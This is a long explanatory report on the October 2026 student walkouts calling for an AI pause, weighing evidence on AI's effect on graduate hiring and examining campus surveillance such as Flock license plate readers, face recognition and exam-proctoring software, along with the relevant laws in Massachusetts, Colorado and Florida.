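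This comparison is somewhat unfair to the AI protest because Colorado has hundreds of high schools and far fewer colleges. Both totals also come from organizers, and a school can count as taking part whether five students leave or half do. Emunah Zalkin, a junior at an alternative high school near downtown Denver, told KUNC that roughly half of Zalkin's classmates joined, but that was one school, probably a small one.

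Hundreds of students from several high schools met in Denver's La Alma-Lincoln Park, several times the "dozens" that reporters saw at the AI protests in Boston and Purchase. Marvin McNeil left a math class at Manuel High School and walked three miles to the park with a handful of friends. News From The States reported that they listened to student speakers, visited tables where local groups offered resources, and marched around the neighborhood.

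High school students also risked more by missing class than most college students do. Melat Kiros, a Democratic candidate for Congress who spoke in the park, said that students had faced online harassment and threats of suspension. A few counter-protesters provoked the crowd, and some students shoved them and hit them with water bottles. Denver police reported at least five assaults or altercations, two citations for graffiti and no arrests, and said three people went to the hospital.

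Kennedy thought the cause resonated because there was "a lot of ICE activity in our state." Students at the park spoke of friends and relatives, and one described herself as a descendant of immigrants. AI can feel just as personal to someone who can't find a first job, but the extinction warnings that prompted the national freeze campaign concern systems that don't exist yet. This may partly explain why the AI walkouts were smaller. Kennedy's group also seems to have been good at reaching teenagers.

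A state survey found that most Coloradans dislike AI, so low turnout at the walkouts would not be evidence that people there like it. *Majority of Coloradans dislike AI, new survey finds* (Wilson, 2026) reported the results on September 16, about a month before the walkouts. Respondents also viewed data centers and the leaders of AI companies unfavorably. These results are broadly in line with national polls from that September, in which most adults said AI was developing too fast.

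The strength of the survey's evidence depends on its sample and the wording of its questions. A "majority" could be 51 percent or 80 percent, and people who dislike AI don't necessarily support a freeze. The survey covered Coloradans in general, so it can't show what students at Mines or Colorado State thought. It does suggest that protesters in Denver or Fort Collins were unlikely to find the public enthusiastic about AI.

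### Florida A&M University

FAMU is a public, historically Black university in Tallahassee, Florida's capital. States, churches and charities founded historically Black colleges and universities to educate Black students when most other colleges excluded them.

White (2026) covered the protest for the local station WTXL in *Florida A&M students join nationwide walkout calling for a pause*, published at 9:47 p.m. on October 20. The report is good evidence that a walkout took place, unlike the organizers' forecasts for several of the Boston colleges. The hour, meeting place and turnout remain unclear.

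According to White, the FAMU students were concerned about surveillance, privacy and job prospects. Jobs also came up at SUNY Purchase and in Boston. Surveillance and privacy were less prominent at those protests, although Irreplaceable's national call mentioned both. White's summary doesn't include education, which was the main subject of Matt Bach's speech in Boston.

A reporter's summary of a protest can't show how many students shared each concern. "Surveillance" is also broad. It could mean police cameras, companies that collect personal data, or software that monitors students during exams, and each would need a different remedy.

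Dream Defenders may have organized the FAMU walkout, since WTXL filed the story under that name, along with "national day of action." But the label doesn't establish whether the group organized the walkout, sent a speaker or just had members in the crowd. Young activists founded Dream Defenders in Florida in 2012, after the killing of Trayvon Martin, a Black teenager. In 2013 its members occupied part of the state Capitol in Tallahassee for a month. Policing has long been one of its main issues, which might help explain why surveillance came up at FAMU. Dream Defenders was not among the 22 partners that Irreplaceable listed on October 16, so if it did organize the walkout, the national call had spread beyond those partners.

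FAMU students also had a separate dispute over campus policing that fall, which could easily be confused with the AI walkout. The campus police had signed a 287(g) agreement, named after a section of federal immigration law. Under these agreements, ICE trains and authorizes local officers to do some of the work of immigration agents. According to *Students across Florida protest university partnerships with ICE* (Heredia, 2026), Florida is the only state where university police departments take part in immigration enforcement.

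The news site Capital B reported that FAMU students had been criticizing administrators since the previous fall over the campus police's partnership with ICE. Three days after the AI walkout, *FAMU Students Protest Campus Police Partnership With ICE* (McMorris, 2026) reported that student organizers were planning a homecoming protest to demand that the campus police leave the partnership.

The homecoming protest shouldn't count toward the AI walkout's turnout. There is no sign that the same organizers ran both protests, or that the students who left class on October 20 were talking about immigration when they mentioned surveillance. Some students may well have gone to both, since anyone worried about campus police working with ICE has reason to worry about tools that help police identify and track people.

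Different people would also have to act on each demand. FAMU's administrators signed the police agreement, so students could reasonably press them to end it, although Governor Ron DeSantis strongly supports such partnerships. The administrators can't freeze AI development, but they could decide which AI products the university buys and what data those products collect, which would address part of the privacy concern.

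Trust between students and administrators was already poor. Capital B traced the tension to the choice of Marva Johnson, an ally of DeSantis, as university president in May 2025. The university later merged some majors, including Africana studies, and dropped a fine arts degree. Students suspected the changes were meant to satisfy the Trump administration, which was campaigning against diversity programs. The university said low enrollment was part of the reason.

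Johnson's administration, like the one at Mines, has embraced AI. In its account of a campus forum on AI strategy where Johnson spoke, FAMU said it was preparing students to lead with "knowledge, confidence and innovation" as AI reshapes industries. This was a general policy statement, and it is unclear whether the university responded to the students who walked out. The university and the protesters could agree that AI will change the jobs open to graduates, but FAMU wanted to train students for that change, while the protesters wanted AI development to pause.

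## The worry about jobs

Jobs came up at SUNY Purchase, in Boston and at FAMU, usually as a fear that AI will take the entry-level work students are training for. More exactly, the fear is that AI will lead employers to hire far fewer beginners in those occupations. This is narrower than a prediction of mass unemployment, and it could come true while the total number of jobs keeps growing. Layoff counts wouldn't include students who never get a first job offer.

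The claim is also mostly about the future. Figures through 2026 can show whether employers have started hiring fewer beginners for the work AI does best, but proving that AI is the cause is much harder.

### How AI could remove entry-level jobs

The simplest way for a firm to cut entry-level jobs is to keep its current staff and stop replacing juniors who leave or get promoted. Nobody loses a job, so there is no announcement and nothing for a union to fight, but applicants find fewer openings.

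AI could also take over the tasks on which beginners learn, which may not cost firms much but would deprive beginners of practice. NPower (2026), a nonprofit that trains people for technology jobs, studied entry-level technology roles with the Burning Glass Institute, a labor-market research group. Their examples of beginners' work include helpdesk tickets, data entry, software testing and basic coding. Fortune (2025) reported that Aneesh Raman, an executive at LinkedIn, made a similar argument about the simple coding and debugging that junior developers used to do.

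In testimony to the US Senate, Heck distinguished between the number of entry-level jobs and what people learn in them, and suggested that the loss of learning may matter more. Someone could spend two years in a job approving a chatbot's output and come out knowing less than earlier recruits did. NPower found employers asking early-career candidates for two to three years of experience. Because trained workers can leave, each firm has a reason to let other firms do the training. If they all do this, there will eventually be a shortage of experienced people.

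Finally, one experienced worker with AI might replace several juniors. A senior accountant who used to have three assistants write first drafts could check an AI's drafts instead. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) offer a possible explanation for why beginners would suffer most. Generative AI is good at codified knowledge, which people can write down and teach from a textbook, and this is much of what a new graduate has to offer. Experienced workers also have tacit knowledge, which comes from practice and is harder to automate.

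### What could offset the losses

Higher productivity doesn't always mean fewer workers. Suppose AI lets each bookkeeper at a firm handle 50 percent more clients. With the same number of clients, the firm needs a third fewer bookkeepers. But if a one-third price cut brings in 50 percent more clients, it needs all of them. The result depends on how strongly customers respond to lower prices, which economists call the elasticity of demand. Few businesses would buy 50 percent more bookkeeping because it got cheaper. Software may be different, since many organizations want programs they can't afford.

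New tasks could also appear, such as checking AI output or building services that used to cost too much. Matt Sigelman, president of the Burning Glass Institute, says AI "automates tasks" rather than jobs. In his account, quoted in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, the time saved could go to more valuable work, lower costs could create new demand, or employers could keep the savings.

*Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), a report from the consultancy McKinsey, estimates that the US economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces. But it also expects that roughly 11 million workers may have to leave declining occupations, and that only about one in seven workers could move into a growing job with little or no retraining. The growth would be mostly in healthcare, construction and management. That is little comfort to someone two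 years into an accounting degree, and management jobs are rarely entry-level.

Even if new jobs eventually replace the old ones, people who graduate before then may spend their first working years in jobs that teach them little.

### The missing white-collar jobs

The largest recent estimate came out a month after the walkouts. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, covered a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a group that former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded. The researchers estimated that there would be about 33.4 million white-collar jobs had white-collar employment kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. There are about 31.9 million, which is roughly 1.5 million, or 4.5 percent, fewer.

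White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place," which matches the students' worry better than layoffs would. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings was also 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average in industries with widespread AI use, but it barely changed across the broader economy.

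The estimate of 1.5 million measures how far employment fell short of an old trend, not how many jobs AI took. Growth might have slowed anyway as the population aged, and the researchers say that higher interest rates and the reversal of pandemic hiring may also have contributed. AI is a more plausible cause of the later part of the decline than of its start, because ChatGPT was about five months old in April 2023 and few firms could have reorganized an office around it by then.

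The job-posting figures are better evidence of a problem specific to beginners, although a gap of 3 to 8 percent is modest. On its *All Research* page, the Burning Glass Institute describes the report as covering new routes between jobs as well as fewer entry-level openings.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

Brynjolfsson and colleagues have the most detailed evidence for the students' claim. They used anonymous records from ADP, a payroll company, to follow the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, these firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month.

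The researchers sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure, which measures how many of an occupation's tasks AI can do or help with. Their main measure relies on how GPT-4, an OpenAI model, rated individual tasks. They then compared employment in June 2026 with employment in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10 percent in the three least exposed. Young people's employment in the most exposed groups was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the least exposed (89 instead of 110, from a starting level of 100). That shortfall was 15 percent in data through July 2025, so the gap has widened. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and the researchers found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

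Fewer hires explain the gap. Young workers in exposed occupations did not start leaving or losing their jobs more often than other young workers. Base pay, which excludes bonuses and stock, hardly changed either.

The researchers also used data from Anthropic on how people use Claude. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where people mostly used it to do tasks for them, and much less clearly in those where people used it for help doing tasks themselves. This is some of the better evidence that AI has something to do with the decline, because a general slump in office work would not obviously produce that difference.

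The pattern also varies by region. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 21 percent in the West (which includes Colorado), 13 percent in the Northeast (which includes Massachusetts) and 7 percent in the South (which includes Florida).

These numbers may be too large for the country as a whole. ADP's clients in the study are bigger than typical firms, and young people may have found similar work at small or new firms outside the sample. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was about 13 percentage points in the payroll data. In a large Census Bureau survey, it was only about 2 points, and the margin of error included zero. But both sources show a gap of more than 20 points in professional, information and financial services, where many graduates hope to work.

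*You're (not) Hired* (Tucker 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, provides a check using administrative records instead of data from one company's clients. Comparing industries within states, it found that employment of 22- to 24-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of industries fell by 12 percent over the ten quarters after ChatGPT appeared, again mainly because hiring dropped.

### Unemployment and underemployment among graduates

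The payroll figures cover young workers in general. The usual source for graduates is the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, or New York Fed (2026), which counts people aged 22 to 27 who have at least a bachelor's degree and are not enrolled in school. *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026), a report on the local news site FingerLakes1.com, gave the latest figures on November 10. Unemployment among recent graduates was 5.2 percent, and 42.5 percent were underemployed, the New York Fed's term for working in jobs that typically don't require a degree.

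In the first quarter of 2026, unemployment among graduates was 5.7 percent and underemployment was 41.5 percent, according to Quartz (2026). Since then unemployment has fallen, while underemployment has risen by a point. More graduates apparently found work, though not necessarily work they had studied for.

The 42.5 percent underemployment rate among recent graduates is high, but the rate was also high long before ChatGPT. In *Class of 2026*, the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with ties to organized labor, points out that it was higher as late as 2017. The definition also doesn't account for pay. The New York Fed counts a job as a college job if at least half of the people doing it say a bachelor's degree is necessary, so a well-paid sales manager could count as underemployed.

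New college graduates used to have lower unemployment than workers in general. *New U.S. college grads now have higher unemployment than the average worker* (Olson, 2026) dates the reversal to early 2019, before the pandemic and ChatGPT, so AI can't have started it. Something may have made it worse since then, because the gap had reached a record by June 2026.

Comparisons with young people who didn't go to college need care as well. Waldron notes in *What's behind the decreasing college graduate unemployment advantage?* that their labor force participation fell by 2.6 percentage points between 2006 and 2025, compared with 0.8 points for young graduates. People who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed, so the group's unemployment rate can fall without anyone finding a job.

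Job outcomes by major do not closely match AI exposure. *The 13 college majors with the highest unemployment*, a summary by the Mexican university UDLAP, gives anthropology an unemployment rate of almost 8 percent and lists several arts majors near the top. Few people would attribute a shortage of anthropology jobs to chatbots. Nursing had the lowest underemployment of any major, at 12.8 percent, according to JBizNews' *College Grads Face Unemployment Above National Rate for Fifth Straight Year*. The New York Fed published its figures by major in February 2026, but they describe 2024, so they can't show how computing or engineering graduates of 2026 are doing.

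A Census Bureau working paper, *Graduating Into Disruption*, has better evidence on those two fields. Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026) worked out which jobs graduates of each major usually took before generative AI spread, and how exposed those jobs were to AI. Palmer (2026), in *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads*, reported that computer science, engineering, accounting and journalism were among the most exposed majors, and nursing and education among the least.

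For the most exposed majors, the chance of having a job soon after graduation fell by 5 percentage points compared with the years before ChatGPT, and initial earnings fell by 13 percent. About half of the earnings loss came from lower pay within the industries that usually hire these graduates, and the rest came from graduates moving into lower-paying industries such as restaurants and retail. The losses shrank as people got further into their careers but remained substantial for these majors.

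A 13 percent pay cut is a serious loss, comparable to graduating into a large recession, but it is far from the disappearance of entry-level work. In both this paper and Tucker's other study, the decline began almost as soon as ChatGPT appeared, which is puzzling. Some employers may have held back on hiring because they expected AI to improve, but something else going wrong at about the same time would also explain such a quick effect.

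Irene Chang, who graduated from Georgia Tech in May with a degree in industrial and systems engineering, told NPR that about 450 applications had led to about 19 interviews and no offers. Individual cases like this don't show why the search is so hard, and the headline of NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) adds that economists "aren't so sure" AI is to blame.

### Studies that find little or no effect

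The summer of 2026 was a good time to check whether AI had started shutting graduates out of work, because unemployment among young graduates is nearly two percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) uses the government's monthly household survey to compare that summer with the previous four. It also examines whether graduates aged 22 to 25 had done worse than older graduates or young people without degrees.

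Fairlie and Wu found no spike in graduate unemployment and no statistically significant rise relative to either comparison group. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking raised the unemployment rate by nearly two percentage points but didn't change these findings. The results are a useful correction to gloomier forecasts, such as the one they quote from Larry Fink, chief executive of the investment firm BlackRock, who feared that this year's graduates could face the highest unemployment in years.

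However, three of the four earlier summers came after ChatGPT's release. A slow decline that began in 2023 would already be part of the baseline, so it would not look like a spike in 2026. A computer science graduate who takes a job in a restaurant also doesn't count as unemployed. The survey is fairly small once researchers divide it by age and occupation, so a moderate effect could go undetected. Fairlie and Wu's result is strong evidence against a sudden collapse, but it is compatible with much of what the payroll study found.

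The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* blames a general lack of hiring. It argues that employers are hiring less across industries, including those that employ few young graduates, and that workers are holding on to the jobs they have. This is particularly hard on people who don't have a job yet. It also notes that the information sector, where one might expect AI to matter most, employs only 2.3 percent of young college graduates.

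The point about general hiring is good and probably explains much of what graduates are experiencing. The 2.3 percent figure is less persuasive, because AI exposure depends more on occupation than on industry. An accountant at a hospital is not in the information sector but does work that AI can help with.

Findings also differ on where displaced graduates go. The Economic Innovation Group's *How Students and Recent Grads are Responding to the Rise of AI* found no sign of young graduates working outside their fields, but the Census paper found some moving into restaurants and retail. The Economic Innovation Group also found that students weren't avoiding degrees exposed to AI, which suggests that many people who worry about AI and jobs are still willing to prepare for those jobs.

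### Separating AI from interest rates and over-hiring

An invented example shows why economists disagree. Suppose a software company hired 100 graduate programmers in 2022 and 60 in 2026. AI may not explain all of that 40 percent fall. Interest rates started to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, and higher rates discourage firms from borrowing to expand. The company may also have hired too many people in the pandemic boom, in which case 100 was unusually high.

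A better comparison would take three steps:

1. Start from a normal year. If the company hired 75 programmers in 2019, the fall is from 75 to 60, or 20 percent.
2. Find beginners who faced the same interest rates but whose work AI can't do. Say the company also hires graduates to install equipment, and their number went from 50 to 46, a fall of 8 percent. That leaves 12 percentage points to explain.
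3. Look at experienced programmers. If the company cut its hiring of them just as much, customers probably want less software. If that hiring held up, the problem is specific to beginners, as the AI explanation predicts.

This would still mislead if programmers and installers responded differently to interest rates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested for that using an existing measure of each occupation's sensitivity to rates. Rate-sensitive occupations, such as construction, tend to have low AI exposure. When they allowed for rates, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was still about 18 points. But the measure comes from data before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss some of how the 2022 rate increases affected office work.

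The starting date makes a large difference in the real data too. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points, relative to the least exposed, between 2018–2019 and the middle of 2020. It then fell by about 30 points. Anyone who measured from the 2020 peak would blame AI for all 30, although the first 13 only reversed the earlier rise. Relative employment was back to its 2018–2019 level by November 2022 and kept falling for more than three years, by about another 17 points. Over-hiring doesn't explain that later decline well. Leaving out computer occupations hardly changed the result, so the decline isn't just technology companies correcting their over-hiring.

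The comparison with experienced workers is weaker than it looks. Most of them already have jobs, so their numbers can hold steady even if firms stop hiring them. The Economist reports that two Google economists, Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, found that job postings in exposed occupations fell as sharply for senior workers as for junior ones, and that the decline began before ChatGPT. Google sells AI, but that is no reason to dismiss the finding. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply in part with hiring data, in which firms hired too few young workers in exposed occupations to maintain their numbers, after cutting back, but did not do this to other groups.

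Education is the hardest factor to rule out. When the researchers adjusted for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the gap fell from about 18 points to 9. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well reduced it to 8 points, which was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Something else may have hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic. Or AI may compete with the skills colleges teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's own effect. The data can't separate these explanations, because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has a workforce with more than 35 percent college graduates. But a similar divergence appears in jobs that few graduates do, which is evidence that schooling doesn't explain all of it.

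### How far the evidence supports the worry

Hiring of young people has weakened most in the occupations where AI can do the most, and AI is probably part of the reason. It would be surprising if AI had no effect, because hiring differs between jobs where it automates work and jobs where it assists workers, and the decline continued long after the pandemic boom had reversed. But AI could easily account for less than half of the difficulty graduates describe. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive, not causal.

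The stronger claim, that AI is removing entry-level jobs altogether, has little support so far. Even in the payroll data, the number of exposed jobs held by young workers fell by only 11 percent. Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. Fairlie and Wu note that Sam Altman of OpenAI has since said he expected more displacement by now than has occurred. Amodei could still be right, since the models keep improving and many firms have barely started using them, but employment figures through mid-2026 show nothing close to a loss of half.

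How much a student should worry depends a good deal on the major. Computing and accounting students have good reason to expect a harder job search and lower starting pay than graduates had five years earlier. Engineering students have nearly as much reason, though the field is broad and inspecting a mine is harder to automate than writing code. Nursing and education students have much less reason to fear that AI will take their first jobs.

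## The worry about surveillance

White summarized the FAMU students' concerns, but it is unclear which kind of surveillance worried them. Boston 25 News did not list surveillance among the Boston speakers' topics, although "democracy" and "public safety" could include it. Irreplaceable itself complained about AI companies, not campus police.

The worry about surveillance at FAMU was probably about policing. The campus police had signed an agreement with ICE, and McMorris explained that the program's task force model lets officers use limited immigration powers during routine police work, so a stop for a broken taillight could become an immigration matter. Capital B reported that dozens of students had already protested the agreement. Orlando Weekly counted at least 15 public universities and colleges in Florida with such agreements, although the law doesn't require them.

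Schools Drop ICE, which Irreplaceable listed among its walkout partners, was also campaigning to get license plate readers off campuses. The Bulwark's *The Next Frontier of the Deportation Wars* describes that campaign, a joint effort with a coalition of students, faculty, unions and alumni. This doesn't show that anyone at FAMU walked out over plate readers. But they are a good case to examine because many campuses have them and the records of who searches their data are unusually detailed.

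### From a photograph to a person's movements

An ordinary security camera produces hours of video that somebody has to watch. Software removes most of that work, in four steps:

1. Cameras photograph every car or face that passes. On a campus, other systems may already log ID-card swipes, Wi-Fi connections and logins.
2. Software turns each picture into something a computer can search. With a car, it finds the plate and reads the characters. With a face, it converts the image into a long list of numbers and compares that list with others made from photographs of known people. The closer the lists, the more alike the faces, and somebody has to decide how close is close enough.
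3. The system attaches a time and place to each record and pools it with records from other cameras, sometimes in other states.
4. An officer enters a plate number or a photograph and gets back a list of sightings.

One sighting at a campus gate reveals very little, but forty sightings in a month could show where a student works, prays and spends the night. Some of them could have been recorded before anyone suspected the student of anything.

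Very little of this surveillance needs frontier AI. Police used license plate readers long before ChatGPT, and newer AI mostly adds the ability to search by description. The Bulwark notes that a system able to find a driver by a Los Angeles Lakers bumper sticker could just as easily find one with a sticker reading "No Kings," a slogan of protests against President Trump.

### What Flock's cameras store and who can search them

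Flock Safety, based in Atlanta, is the most prominent seller of these cameras. More than 5,000 law enforcement agencies in 49 states use its products. *Students Push Colleges to “De-Flock”* (Whitford, 2026) reports that the company wouldn't say how many colleges have its plate readers. A recent study identified at least 150, and the campaign that Schools Drop ICE joined had found 75 from public information.

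At California Polytechnic State University (Cal Poly), cameras cover every vehicle entrance and exit. They record each car's plate, make and model along with the date, time and location, the student newspaper Mustang News reported. They also record its color, damage, bumper stickers and tire type. Flock normally deletes records after 30 days, though customers can arrange a different period. Deletion doesn't affect copies that an officer has already saved to a case file.

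Flock says camera owners control access to their images, and Signal Ohio explains that owners can share them with other police agencies through the company's network. Flock told Senator Ron Wyden in 2025 that 75 percent of its police customers had joined its national lookup tool, which lets any member search every other member's cameras. Stanley, an analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), calls the result "a giant nationwide warrantless surveillance infrastructure." The description is loaded but mostly fair. On one day in March 2025, the Dallas police ran immigration-related searches across more than 6,500 camera networks with over 77,000 devices.

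ICE has no contract with Flock, but there are several ways around that:

- ICE officials have asked local police to run searches for them. Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported* puts the number of lookups for federal immigration purposes at more than 4,000.
- Local police can sign up for alerts from an FBI list of wanted plates, some of which ICE has labeled "Immigration Violator."
- A camera's owner can let a federal agency in. A school district in Huffman, Texas, gave Customs and Border Protection access to its plate readers, according to The Independent.
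- Activists say some officers have shared their passwords with ICE agents, though this is harder to check.

The figure of 4,000 comes from the reasons officers typed when they searched, over roughly a year in which police made millions of searches. Counting keywords such as "ICE" or "immigration" misses immigration searches for which the officer typed "investigation," and may include some searches unrelated to deportation.

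Another Texas school district, Alvin, shows how widely camera access can be shared. From December 2025 to early January, more than 3,000 agencies made over 733,000 searches of its cameras. Thirty of those agencies gave immigration-related reasons for 620 searches, fewer than one in a thousand. Thousands of police departments are unlikely to have had business with one Texas school district, so most were probably searching every camera open to them, including Alvin's.

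Piedmont Exedra (2026), a California news site, reported that several police leaders confirmed running such searches to help the Department of Homeland Security. Latin Times reported no evidence that the school districts had made immigration searches themselves or known about those of outside agencies. This may be the most troubling part for a college, because a university could promise students in good faith that its police won't help ICE while an officer from a distant agency searches its cameras to do so.

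Flock has responded with filters that block immigration-related searches. They apply automatically in some states where the law requires it. Elsewhere, an agency's administrator can switch them on, which helps at a college whose police want the filters but presumably does little at one whose police have agreed to work with ICE.

### Errors and misuse

A camera that reads the license plate of every passing car can make many mistakes even if its error rate is small. If it read 99 percent of plates correctly and 10,000 cars passed in a day, it would misread 100 plates. Nearly all of those misreadings would match nothing, but occasionally one would match the plate of a stolen car.

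Police can also draw the wrong conclusion from an accurate camera reading. In 2020, officers in Aurora, Colorado, held a woman and four girls at gunpoint because their car's plate number matched that of a stolen motorcycle from Montana. Checking the state or the type of vehicle would have revealed the mistake. The city later paid $1.9 million. In 2025, a police sergeant in Columbine Valley, a Denver suburb, accused Chrisanna Elser of stealing a package, partly because Flock cameras had recorded Elser's vehicle nearby. Elser had to collect video and location records to show otherwise.

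Deliberate misuse is better documented than error. The Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm, found at least 21 cases in which police officers used Flock systems for stalking. An Illinois officer searched 140 times in 18 months for the plates of three women he had dated and an ex-boyfriend of one of them. An Iowa sheriff searched for his wife's plate 700 times.

Twenty-one cases is few for a product with thousands of police customers, but the count includes only those that reached the press or public records. Flock says its audit system led to the firing and arrest of five officers. The system is a real safeguard because a log makes it possible to prove what an officer did, although stopping the officer in the Illinois case evidently took a long time.

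Whole departments have broken their own rules too. In May 2026, an audit by police in Dayton, Ohio, found that agencies had searched the city's cameras more than 7,000 times for immigration enforcement, against city policy. City workers, unsure whether the cameras were off, covered them with trash bags.

### Face recognition, exam software and student accounts

Plate readers are one of several surveillance tools on campus. In *He Wanted Privacy. His College Gave Him None*, an investigation of a typical college for The Markup, García Mathewson (2023) also found homework trackers and test-taking software. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, has described plate readers that colleges supposedly installed to enforce parking rules, as well as drones and gunshot sensors.

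Face recognition raises the most serious question about unequal errors. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested many algorithms and found that false matches were often 10 to 100 times as common for Black and Asian faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm. The best systems had much smaller gaps even then and have improved a good deal since, so the figure doesn't describe every product in 2026. Still, it gives a historically Black university a particular reason to ask for test results before it buys such a system.

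Exam-monitoring software records students through their webcams and flags behavior that might be cheating, such as looking away from the screen. There is little evidence that it works. In a 2021 experiment at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, 30 volunteers took an exam, and six of them cheated at the researchers' request. The software, Proctorio, flagged none of the six. This was one small test, and the software has probably changed since. In 2022, researchers at the University of Louisville found that another program flagged students with darker skin more often than those with lighter skin.

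Even much better software would flag many honest students, because most students don't cheat on a given exam. If 20 of 1,000 students cheat, a program that catches 80 percent of cheaters and flags only 5 percent of everyone else would flag 16 cheaters and 49 honest students, so about three out of four flags would be wrong. A college can manage this if a person reviews each recording with an open mind, but an instructor who treats a flag as proof will punish honest students.

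Scanning students' accounts and posts can produce many false alarms. In Lawrence, Kansas, software that searches school accounts for signs of danger sent officials more than 1,200 alerts in ten months, and they dismissed almost two-thirds of them. Those students were schoolchildren, but colleges have bought similar services. At least 37 colleges used Social Sentinel, which scanned social media for threats, at some point between 2015 and 2022. Some used it to monitor protests.

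### Whether surveillance discourages speech

Many colleges signed contracts with Flock after the pro-Palestinian protests of 2024. Students understandably suspect that administrators wanted to watch protesters, though the timing doesn't prove it. The coalition that campaigned against the cameras at Emory University in Atlanta worried that the university could use them to retaliate against demonstrators. Its members also feared that students who felt watched might avoid class, friends or medical care.

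Kat Finneran, a doctoral candidate at Ohio State University, told The Bulwark that pro-Palestinian and climate groups were afraid to meet. *Removing Flock cameras is about much more than license plates*, a faculty article in The Stanford Daily, predicted that fewer people would attend certain events and lectures. These fears are plausible, especially for students without citizenship, who have more to lose from being identified, but the evidence for them is testimony and prediction. A proper test would compare attendance at the same kinds of meetings before and after a campus installed cameras, ideally alongside attendance at a similar campus that didn't install them.

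Fear of discipline may discourage protest more than cameras do. Bustos and Rivero (2026), in *A Florida university is being sued for disciplining students*, reported on a lawsuit over Florida International University's treatment of seven students who had joined a silent protest against ICE in March 2026. A university can identify protesters in its own building without AI, though cameras make it easier to identify people in a large crowd.

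### The case for the cameras

Michigan Public's *Why some cities are ditching their Flock license plate readers* (2026) noted that police like plate readers because they help solve crimes. In the best recent example, a gunman killed two students at Brown University in Rhode Island in December 2025, and a witness's tip about a car led the Providence police to search a network of more than 70 Flock cameras. The search helped them identify the suspect, who had also killed an MIT professor at home near Boston. People who want every camera removed should address that case.

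Kent State University in Ohio makes the more everyday argument that the cameras can detect suspicious vehicles and help officers respond quickly. The evidence for this argument is weaker. Flock has claimed that its technology helps solve about 10 percent of reported crime in the United States, but its own employees wrote the study behind that number. Police would have solved some of those cases anyway, using witnesses or ordinary video.

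Tony Torres, a sophomore who campaigned against the Flock license plate readers at Emory, called them "unneeded surveillance" because the university already had regular security cameras. Emory took down a dozen of the readers in September 2026 and said this was not a retreat from safety. Cornell and Penn State announced in October that they were dropping Flock too. Cal Poly told students it would not renew its Flock contract, which ends in May 2027. Ohio State is keeping its cameras, although a safety official there was open to using them more responsibly.

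A college that drops Flock may still use plate readers. KQED's *Stanford Cuts Ties With Flock Safety, Shifts to New Surveillance Vendor* reported that Stanford switched off its Flock cameras in July and signed up for a rival system. The switch could still be an improvement if the new contract limits sharing. Most of the documented harm comes from outside searches and from searches nobody checked. A college that deleted its records after a few days, shared them only for a named investigation and published its search logs would probably keep much of the benefit that mattered at Brown.

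### The law in Massachusetts, Colorado and Florida

Federal law restricts what colleges can disclose from students' education records, but it generally doesn't cover records that campus police create for law enforcement. The rules for camera data therefore come mostly from the states and the colleges' own contracts.

Massachusetts has required a court order for most police face-recognition searches since 2021, with exceptions for emergencies. For plate readers, the main guide is a 2020 ruling by the state's highest court, which held that four cameras on the bridges to Cape Cod revealed too little about a suspect to count as a search under the constitution, but that a large enough network could. Cities can also act on their own. Cambridge, home to MIT and Harvard, was among at least 30 places that had canceled or switched off their Flock plate readers by February 2026, according to Briefly's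 *Some cities are ditching license plate readers over immigration surveillance concerns*.

**Colorado** has gone further, with a 2022 law that requires public agencies, including public colleges such as Mines and Colorado State, to give notice and publish an accountability report before they use face recognition. The law also bars police, in most cases, from using the technology for continuous tracking without a warrant. An older law generally lets government bodies keep footage from passive surveillance for no more than three years, and a 2025 law restricts the sharing of personal data for immigration enforcement. The rules for colleges may develop further, since the advocacy group Student Defense commented publicly on colleges' use of AI at a hearing of the state's Department of Law.

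Florida gives students the least help. It also limits how long agencies can keep plate-reader records to three years, but it exempts data that identifies people from its public records law. The exemption keeps other people from looking up drivers, but it also makes it harder for students to check how campus police use the cameras. Students who want to press their own university can use a toolkit from the ACLU (2025), which includes model student council resolutions on protecting students' rights and guidance on universities' privacy obligations. A resolution is only a formal statement of opinion, so the administration could ignore it.

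## How AI should be adopted in education

Colleges run their own courses, so they can do more about AI in education than about hiring or police cameras, and they can act without waiting for a legislature. Some people want to keep AI out of certain courses or age groups, and others would accept it only if students and teachers agreed first. Many college leaders want to teach its use everywhere, while some colleges let each instructor decide.

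### Who holds which position

Students at Bard College in New York State are among the strongest opponents of AI in class. AI and the Liberal Arts' *Adding Nuance to Student AI Refusal* (2026) describes a conference talk given three days before the walkouts. It mentions campus protests against a planned event promoting generative AI and students' reluctance to do assignments that require thinking with it. The speakers were "both heartened and concerned" by the students' stance, which they thought rested on a limited understanding of the technology.

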